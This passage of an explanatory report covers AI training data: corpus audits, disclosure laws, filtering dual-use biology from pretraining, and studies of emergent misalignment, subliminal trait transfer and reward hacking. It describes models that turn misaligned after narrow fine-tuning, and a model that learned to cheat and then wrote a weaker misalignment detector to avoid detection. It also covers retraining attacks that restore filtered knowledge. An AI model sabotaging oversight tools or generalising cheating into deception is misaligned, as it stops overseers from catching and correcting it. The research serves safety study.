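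Yanai Elazar and colleagues made this kind of audit much easier in 2023 with *What's In My Big Data?*, a set of tools for counting and searching text at very large scale. They applied it to ten corpora totalling 35 terabytes. About half of the documents in RedPajama and in the English part of LAION, an image collection, were duplicates. They also found personal information, toxic language and questions from well-known tests. Training on test questions and their answers can make a model look more capable than it is, which matters for safety as well as for marketing. Developers of open models have since responded to the problems of duplicates and test questions. The Olmo team removes duplicates across its whole web collection, and it searches the later training data for test questions and takes them out.

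The most serious finding was that LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to online images with captions, contained links to child sexual abuse material. LAION, a German non-profit, had compiled the list, and the makers of Stable Diffusion had trained their image generator on part of it. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported the finding in December 2023. He concentrated on entries that LAION's classifier had marked as probably unsafe, and compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 images. LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it published a new version after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups.

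In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) use this case to argue for compulsory disclosure, since the public learned of the material only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. Their argument is fair but incomplete. The case also gives developers an incentive to keep their data private, because the organisation that published its data took the blame, while a company with the same links in a private collection would have faced no questions.

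### Why nobody can audit a closed corpus this way

All of these auditors had the data itself, but someone studying a closed frontier model usually has only its answers. With enough effort, researchers can get a model to reproduce passages it memorised, which proves they were in the corpus. Failure to reproduce a page proves little, since models do not memorise most of what they learn from. Researchers also can't tell from the answers how often something occurred in the corpus or what the filters removed. Dodge's finding about dialect, for example, depended on having the discarded pages.

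Outsiders therefore depend on what companies choose to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Twenty of these cover data, including the five largest sources of each kind, the mix of languages and whether an outsider could rebuild the collection. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

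The lower average is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the researchers replaced many indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But individual companies also disclosed less than before, and in some cases stopped publishing facts they had given a year earlier. IBM scored 95, so detailed disclosure is possible for a company that wants it. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may insist on knowing what they are buying.

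The documents that accompany new models show what low scores look like in practice. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI named three broad sources: public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. It said it filters for quality and personal information, and uses classifiers to help keep out harmful content. In its November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google gave a longer list, including data from its own crawlers, licensed data, data from users of its products and synthetic text. Google also said it respects websites' requests not to crawl them. Neither company gave token counts, proportions or dataset names. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both descriptions fell far short of what EU rules require.

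### What the disclosure rules have produced

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which the Commission describes as a minimal baseline. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that a summary is due by the time the model goes on the market, and that companies may say less about licensed data than about other sources. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. One weakness is that companies report the size of their training data in three broad bands, so any single summary reveals little, as the blogger Maynard notes.

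Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab have been collecting and grading the public summaries. Their first report after enforcement began, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), found that most companies mention Common Crawl without saying which crawls they used. The template has a place to list websites a company crawled itself, but no company had named any. Some of the wording was noncommittal, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a given method to filter illegal content.

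Companies have published many more summaries since August. By December 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80. The lab grades each one for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 C and D+, and DeepSeek-V4 D+ for both. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, received A and A+. These grades are the lab's own judgement, though it has published its method in a peer-reviewed paper. The lab found no summary for another 46 models that it believes need one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and IBM's Granite 4.2, even though IBM ranks top of the transparency index. Some of the missing summaries may exist, because companies often put them on pages that are hard to find.

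In August 2026 the Commission used its powers under the Act for the first time, demanding information from leading developers, including on copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* lists several, including the sources and owners of the data, its approximate size, the collection period, and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material. The law does not require developers to publish the data, and it has no enforcement provision, so the state's attorney general would have to use general consumer law to enforce it. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026)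 reported that OpenAI and Anthropic complied early, but with broad descriptions that gave no detail on particular datasets.

xAI sued instead. It argued that the law violates its right to free speech and takes its property without compensation. Datasets, in the words of its complaint, are "valuable precisely because they are not public", a line that appears in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had offered only generalities about the industry and had not shown what was special about its own data. xAI appealed, and the appeal court heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training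 data?*

### What the silence means

A developer could keep an excellent internal catalogue of its training data and still publish only a vague description. Legal risk may explain this vagueness better than ignorance of the data does. A company that names its sources gives future plaintiffs evidence, and Wan and colleagues mention the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright case. Competitors would also like to know which data mixtures work, since finding the right one takes many experiments.

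Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement* reports that companies have also claimed they cannot trace every source, as one of their official reasons for not publishing summaries. This may be an excuse. If it is true, the critics are partly right. The Olmo record makes the claim believable for individual pages, but not for the main sources.

Developers also argue that bad material makes up a tiny share of a huge corpus. The 3,226 suspected entries Thiel found were about one in 1.8 million, and even if he missed most of the abuse material, the proportion would be small. Filtering should reduce it further. But proportion is a poor guide to harm when the material should not be there at all. Modern data selection also repeats some pages more than others, so a pipeline like Olmo's may show the model a well-written but false or dangerous page seven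 times. How much a small share of documents can change a model is an empirical question.

Most companies that have published EU summaries name Common Crawl, so the raw data for their closed models very probably included the kinds of content that auditors found in open corpora. Outsiders can't tell how much of that content the filters removed, what else they removed with it, or whether anyone at the company checked. A company could answer some of these questions without revealing its secrets by letting an independent auditor search the corpus under a confidentiality agreement, though the auditor would find only what it thought to look for.

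## Does changing the pretraining data change the finished model?

The most direct way to learn how a corpus affects a model is to train the model more than once and change only the corpus. Academic and non-profit groups rarely do this, because every version needs its own pretraining run. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), one run takes about 20,000 hours of processor time, or $35,000, for a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. DeepSeek's corpus is 60 times larger, but a model with 6.9 billion parameters can already answer exam questions and follow instructions.

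Two experiments at this scale provide the best evidence so far. One removed a body of biology knowledge from the corpus to limit what the model could do, and the other changed the text about AI systems to see how the model would tend to behave. The experiments are not fully independent, because Kyle O'Brien worked on both and the second used the unfiltered model from the first as its baseline.

### Taking out dual-use biology

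In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) set out to build open-weight models that had never learned certain facts relevant to biological weapons, because nobody can monitor a model that runs on a stranger's computer. They built a two-stage filter that needs little compute. For the first stage, a language model extracted technical terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive topics. The resulting list has about 6,000 terms, according to the project's web page, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*. A program flags any document that contains at least two of them, and more than 90 per cent of documents pass without further review.

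In the second stage, a classifier processes the flagged documents and selects which to remove. It can keep, for example, a news story about a hospital outbreak that uses two listed terms. Because the classifier processes under a tenth of the corpus, it needs only 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model.

The stronger of the two filters skips the classifier and drops every document flagged by the keyword list. It removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents, and 9.36 per cent of those in a final stage of 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. The weaker filter used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96 per cent there, which means the classifier classified nearly half of the flagged documents in that stage as harmless. The stronger filter therefore probably discards a good deal of ordinary science.

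The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about knowledge close to dangerous topics but fairly harmless in itself. Such tests are easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four options, and the team trained its models only to the point of scoring 50 per cent. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

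The researchers attacked their own models by training them further on the material they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters) and 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack throughout, while defences added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of those defences, trains a model to scramble its internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. It failed quickly even when the researchers retrained the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The same retraining did not change the filtered models' scores, presumably because they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

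Ten thousand steps is less protection than it sounds, because the attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can run it for that long can easily run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing power, since the makers of the WMDP tests and datasets reported spending more than $200,000 on them. Nobody knows how much text of that quality a real attacker would need.

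Filtering gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. An agent with live web access can look for such passages itself, so filtering the pretraining data does not by itself determine what the agent can do. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the passage could also read it, which limits how much the model adds. That argument is fair for a single fact but weaker for a task that requires understanding and combining fifty papers.

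Circuit breaking did help here, because models with that defence did badly even when given a passage containing the answer. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

The team also tried adding false biology to the corpus, on the theory that a misinformed model would be safer than an ignorant one. But this often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models better at guessing from the wording of the answer options.

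### Filtering at Anthropic, and filtering by token

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and the model's score on harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so they describe the fall from 8.7 to 5.8 points above that level as a 33 per cent reduction. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

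In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomed the Anthropic results as similar to his own. The two sets of results do point in the same direction, but the unfiltered Anthropic model scored barely better than guessing, which left little room for filtering to lower the score. The team also did not test whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

Chen and colleagues also found that choosing a filter by its classifier's accuracy alone can lead to the wrong choice. Of the several classifiers they tested on labelled documents, a large Claude model with written instructions was the most accurate. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they had a small classifier flag documents and the large model check them. Training on the filtered data slightly increased the resulting model's harmful knowledge, probably because a language model had written the labelled documents, which differ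 from real web pages.

All these filters keep or discard whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested filtering individual tokens instead, so a war report could stay in the corpus without its two sentences about treating a disease. The study used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because its models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the model could still read those tokens but was not trained to predict them. In another, they were replaced with a placeholder.

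The placeholder version worked best. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 as much compute. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging for frontier models. However, the study's models span only about a hundredfold range of compute, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending a trend line below the smallest model. Without relying on that trend line, the study also found that the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and did only slightly worse in biology. An attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the medical knowledge as with a leading unlearning method.

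A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its pretraining data, but how well it does so depends on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with placeholders refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the others. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily tell words it has learned to predict from words it hasn't. But this separation is crude. The filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily permit one and forbid the other.

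Medicine is also a convenient choice of subject because it has a large vocabulary of its own, whereas much dangerous knowledge is a small part of a useful field and shares that field's vocabulary.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

A model can't state a fact it lacks, but a tendency such as deceiving users doesn't depend on any particular fact. Some researchers worry that models learn such tendencies from the web, which is full of stories, news and technical papers about AI systems that lie or seize power. A model that has learned to predict this text may, when told it is an AI, predict that it will do the same. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

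The researchers trained four main versions of one model. The first was trained on the ordinary corpus. The second was trained on the same corpus after a keyword filter had removed most text about AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent machines and creatures, such as the computer HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents. The other two versions were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text. These documents imitated news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots, and showed an AI facing a high-stakes decision and behaving either well or badly.

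The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each of which describes a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor, and can either make it follow the developer's specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to check whether the effect carried over. The table gives the share of bad choices. The post-training figures come from tests in which the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

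| Text about AI in the corpus | Matched, before post-training | Held out, before | Matched, after post-training | Held out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Bad examples in the last 9% of training | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Bad examples in the last 1% | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
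| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Good examples in the last 1% | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Changing the pretraining data changed how the models behaved before post-training. With the same architecture and nearly the same corpus, the share of bad choices on the matched questions ranged from 1 to 74 per cent, depending on a small amount of text about AI.

The evidence that ordinary web text makes models worse is less clear. Random guessing between two options would score about 50 per cent, and because the researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, always choosing the first option would score exactly 50. The unfiltered model was the most inclined to choose by position, so its 45 per cent may reflect confusion as much as bad intentions. The rise to 51 per cent with bad examples has the same weakness, and there was no rise on held-out questions.

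The models given bad examples late in training are better evidence, because they chose the bad action far more often than chance, even in situations the documents did not cover. Each late version also needed less text, about 500 million tokens of examples compared with 5.5 billion for the version given them throughout. This makes late-stage data a practical place for developers to intervene, since they usually choose it more carefully than the bulk of the web corpus.

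Adding good examples had a larger effect than removing bad ones. This may be partly because the examples prepared the model for the specific test questions. Each matched question had about 2,800 documents describing good behaviour in similar circumstances. The held-out questions reduce this concern but do not remove it, because the same Claude model wrote both sets of questions in the same format. The good examples had less effect on other behaviour, and most broad traits hardly changed on standard personality questionnaires.

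The experiment cannot show how much of the harm comes from fiction, because the filter removed stories, news and safety research together, and the added documents were also a mixture. The team separately tested fiction about good AI, including public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion. These stories improved behaviour much less than documents about specific high-stakes decisions. The researchers suggest that this is because most of a novel's text is plot and scenery, so it contains little AI behaviour per thousand tokens.

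### What survives post-training

For released models, these differences matter only if they persist through the later stages of training. Tice and colleagues post-trained every version in the same way, on 2.15 million example conversations and then about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The gaps narrowed, but the model trained on good examples throughout still made about a quarter as many bad choices as the unfiltered one.

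The model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining was the worst of the four main versions before post-training, but afterwards it made fewer bad choices than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. Someone who inspected its corpus would probably have predicted the opposite. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has a clear concept of it. But that explanation should also apply to the models given bad examples late, and they remained worse than the unfiltered model. Perhaps they had too little time to learn the concept before post-training began, or perhaps the result is partly luck. The researchers could afford only one training run for each version, so they could not measure how much results vary between random seeds.

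It is also unclear how much pretraining text matters once post-training is thorough. Tice and colleagues gave the same test to ordinary open-weight models of similar size, none of which was trained on the special documents. With the same prompt, OLMo 2 chose badly on 8 per cent of the matched questions, OLMo 3 on 13 per cent and Meta's older Llama 2 on 19 per cent. The comparison with OLMo 3 is the most informative, because Tice and colleagues had copied most of its post-training recipe, yet their own unfiltered model scored 34 per cent. OLMo 3 had more pretraining and also went through reinforcement learning, either of which could explain the gap. In any case, developers have other ways to reach low scores on this test.

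A smaller experiment raises further doubt about whether the effects last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on about 3,000 documents that associated AI with compassion for animals. The resulting model scored 77 per cent on a 26-question test of moral reasoning, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. The advantage disappeared after instruction training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

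The difference in quantity may explain why the effect lasted in the larger study but not in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's. They used about 5 million tokens of documents, while even the late versions in the larger study used a hundred times as many. They also worked with a model that had already finished pretraining. Their result is consistent with the larger study, but it suggests that a few thousand well-meant documents near the end will not protect a model through all the training that follows.

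### The case for keeping some bad text

The idea that models benefit from reading bad material predates these experiments. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reported that models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were also the worst at recognising it. A model that cannot recognise insults is poorly suited to moderating a forum and may fail to detect them in its own output.

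In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of each model's training data. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. One was steering, which finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way while the model writes. The table shows the models' toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on one standard set of prompts.

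| Correction after pretraining | Clean corpus | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A polite instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan posts made the uncorrected model more toxic, but with any of the corrections applied, it was less toxic than the model trained without them. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a network has more ideas to represent than it has separate directions in its internal activity, so rare ideas share directions with others. If toxicity is rare in the training data, suppressing it also disturbs unrelated ideas, whereas a model trained on plenty of toxic text represents toxicity more separately. Consistent with this, simple detectors trained on the models' internal activity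 identified toxic text somewhat more accurately in the model trained on 4chan.

The fall in toxicity from 49.5 to 16.3 under weak steering is better evidence than the fall to 2.6 under strong steering. Strong steering raised the model's loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, which nearly doubles its perplexity, while weak steering raised it only to 2.65. With steering, toxicity was lowest when the training data was 10 per cent 4chan and rose beyond that, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment. Their models were trained on at most 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek's corpus, so the result does not justify recommending 10 per cent for a frontier model.

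These results seem to conflict with the success of the biology filter. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works differently depending on what it is meant to remove. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, and a model can't reconstruct it without them. Rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from ordinary language. To support this explanation, they tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered text.

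This distinction fits most of the evidence, but O'Brien and colleagues offer it as speculation, and the experiment with text about AI fits it only partly. Bad choices are a matter of tendency, and removing that text reduced them, but adding good examples reduced them more. Many of the good examples described an AI that considered the harmful action and decided against it. Developers may therefore get better results by keeping descriptions of bad behaviour and pairing them with a reason to reject it than by removing the subject altogether.

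### What filtering costs, and who does it

Filtering needs little computing, under 1 per cent of the amount used in training for the biology filter. The larger drawback is that it removes useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind. Benchmarks may not reveal this loss, because they contain few questions about any one specialised subject. A model could keep its score on general science and still be less useful to a doctor who asks about a rare infection. Dodge's audit of C4 found this kind of damage in an older filter.

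Adding text also has drawbacks. In the experiment with text about AI, the average score across seven ability tests fell from 49 per cent to 45 when good examples ran throughout the corpus, and to 47 when they came late. Most of the drop came from a few tests, and the score on easy science questions fell from 85 per cent to 74. There was only one run per version, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

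Filtering also gives everyone the same model, although a vaccine laboratory and an anonymous user should not necessarily have access to the same knowledge of virology. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason and describes an alternative that AE Studio developed with the company. The model gets a separate group of extra neurons for each sensitive subject. When a training document is about virology, only the virology group learns from it. The developer can later delete that group or keep it for trusted customers, so four subjects give 16 possible versions of one model. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering, but the tests measured only how well the models predicted text. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure that it ever will.

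Some developers do filter pretraining data for safety. In documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said it had removed harmful pretraining content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, the EleutherAI researcher who had the original idea for the biology experiment, told Fortune that the large companies could easily do such work but reveal almost nothing about it. O'Brien and colleagues also complained in their paper that several developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked.

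Without those details, outsiders have to extrapolate from small models. The trend in Rathi and Radford's results suggests that filters become more effective as models grow. But a filter with a fixed error rate misses 60 times as many documents in a corpus 60 times larger, and a more capable model may need fewer documents to learn a subject.

Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them. Computer security is a likely example, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to attack. A filter could remove published attack code from the pretraining data, but a model that programs well might still be able to write its own.

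## Can harmful effects be foreseen by reading the data?

A filter can only remove text that somebody has judged harmful. That judgement is hard to make because training on data with one narrow flaw can change a model's behaviour on subjects that do not appear in the data. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) demonstrated this effect.

### Insecure code

Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, by training it further on a small set of examples. In each example, a user asks for help with a Python programming task, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. It sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

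How often this happened depended on the questions. The rate was 20 per cent on eight questions the team picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6 per cent on 48 questions it had fixed in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). The lower figure is fairer, but it is still high for a model whose only new training was in bad programming.

Betley's team also trained two comparison models. The one trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect. The other, trained on conversations in which the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes, also seemed unaffected. A scanner that looked for security holes would have rated the harmful and educational datasets about the same, because both contain insecure code. They differed in whether the assistant was deceiving the user, which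 depends on context.

Even the educational data was more harmful than it looked. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it, the model gave misaligned answers at a significant rate when test questions included a remark that the task was for educational purposes. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

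### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A good programmer could have spotted the security holes in Betley's data, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) describes a case where a reader would find nothing. A teacher model that was fond of owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too. According to the summary in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026), numbers, code and written reasoning from a misaligned teacher passed on misalignment in the same way, even after filtering.

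Some of the signal is just a slight preference for certain numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment on models with 160 million parameters in which the researchers replaced every number with a random draw, keeping only the frequencies with which the teacher chose its first number. The students still acquired between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect, depending on the trait and the model. Software could detect the teacher's number preference by comparing it with an unaltered copy, but no one could tell from the frequencies that they reflect a preference for owls. Testing the student only for the teacher's own trait is not enough either, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits can strengthen instead.

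Askin and colleagues showed that the effect can be large with ordinary text. They misaligned a "teacher" model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and had it answer harmless questions. A second AI model removed any misaligned answers. A "student" model trained on the remaining answers gave misaligned responses 58 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent before training and 83 per cent for the teacher. When the teacher answered mathematics problems instead, the student's rate was 26 per cent.

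They also tried a method in which the student writes all the text and the teacher only scores the student's tokens. The student's rate rose to 67 per cent. The method closely resembles the last stage of DeepSeek's post-training. Nobody can read the text before this kind of training, so safety depends on checking the teacher.

In these experiments, the teacher and student start from the same underlying model. This is realistic when a company trains one of its models on another's output, but much less so when a model is trained on web pages written by many unrelated chatbots.

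### Cheating in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because the model produces its own training material. A developer can read the tasks and scoring rules in advance, but may not notice a way to earn the score without doing the work.

In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, a model that learned to cheat in training became misaligned in other ways. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weaker tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid detection, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Further training on human preferences only partly fixed the model, which then behaved well in chat but stayed misaligned when programming. Removing the episodes of cheating from the training data did not fix the problem either, as Askin and colleagues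 note.

The remedy Anthropic tried was to tell the model in its training prompts that cheating is acceptable. The idea is close to Betley's educational data. If the instructions permit the shortcut, taking it is no longer disobedience, and the model is less likely to generalise from it to other misconduct. Anthropic now uses these "inoculation prompts" in training its production models. In smaller experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained this way showed no misalignment on standard tests, but sentences resembling the inoculation prompt could bring the bad behaviour back, even when they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the model trained on its own outputs, which is closer to reinforcement learning.

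### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open-weight models. They trained each open-weight model on secure and on insecure code, twice with different random seeds, and counted a model as misaligned only if its insecure version was significantly worse than its secure version. For example, one prompt was an unfinished sentence about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" when trained on secure code and "track them down and confront them with a gun" when trained on insecure code.

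GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it with both seeds, and three more showed it with one. This limits how widely Betley's result applies, but it is not very reassuring about frontier models, because the two consistent cases were among the largest models tested, with more than 200 billion parameters each.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that, on average, the model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. OpenAI does not give outsiders intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so for that model they cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to 3 per cent of its usual value. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment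 with almost no loss of performance on the task.

These precautions are useful, but they don't make the harm foreseeable from the data, because someone has to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop. They also failed when the researchers trained models on reckless medical advice instead of code. All 12 models became misaligned, after learning about 39 per cent of the task on average, and none had learned 90 per cent of it before misalignment appeared. Medical harm overlaps with what the test asks about, which explains some of the difference from the code results.

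### What pretraining contributes

Fine-tuning could cause harm partly by eroding post-training and exposing habits learned from the web corpus. To look for signs of this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared how a purely pretrained model and a fine-tuned, misaligned one answered the same questions. Across two sets of 320 and 1,414 questions, the average correlation between the two models' harmlessness scores was about 0.3. That accounts for roughly 9 per cent of the variation, so pretraining seems to influence the outcome without determining it. The models' internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted more, between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in later scores.

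In the same study, Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from real chemistry questions on the website Stack Overflow, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some, which suggests that the quality of data is not a fully reliable guide to whether it will cause harm.

Askin and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing the pretraining data itself, using an artificial world of symbols. Every task had two acceptable answers, and the researchers arbitrarily called one of them misaligned. They pretrained small models on different shares of misaligned answers, trained them all to give the aligned answer, and then fine-tuned them on misaligned answers in a single subject. On the hardest task, raising the misaligned share of the pretraining data from 32.5 to 100 per cent increased the spread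 to other subjects from about 7 to 15 per cent. On the easiest task it made little difference. So earlier exposure can affect how far a later flaw spreads, at least for things a model has learned poorly. But nothing in the artificial world is harmful, and even the lowest misaligned share is far above any plausible share of misaligned text on the web.

### The argument that the effect is predictable

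Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a flaw learned in fine-tuning spreads to prompts that the model already represents as similar to the fine-tuning data. They ran the fine-tuning prompts through the original model and averaged its internal activity to find the centre of the dataset. Then they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that centre. After fine-tuning, prompts nearer the centre tended to draw more malicious answers. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance rose.

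That is a strong relationship, though the method makes it look somewhat stronger than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the noise, and they report the result from the best-performing layer of the network. They also started with a dataset already known to be bad. Their prediction helps a developer choose tests by showing where the misbehaviour will appear, but it does not show whether an unfamiliar dataset will cause any.

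Their other main finding suggests why human readers do badly. When the researchers rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing what it said, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent. Askin and colleagues similarly found that misalignment carried over better to the same kind of task in a new subject, such as from medical to financial advice, than to a different task in the same subject. Someone screening data for dangerous topics would be looking at the subject, which is less informative than the kind of task.

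### Forecasting from the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether anyone can foresee these effects. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, flattery and resistance to oversight. This produced over 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would increase a particular misbehaviour. Ten of the datasets each contain one type of bad behaviour, written subtly enough to get past an AI safety monitor. Six contain only factual questions and answers. The other 16 are samples of real training conversations, most with bad examples mixed in.

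For each question, the researchers gave the model 200 multiple-choice problems before and after fine-tuning. In one problem, a user says they plan to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the bad answer is the one that flatters them. The researchers counted the misbehaviour as having increased only if the change was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

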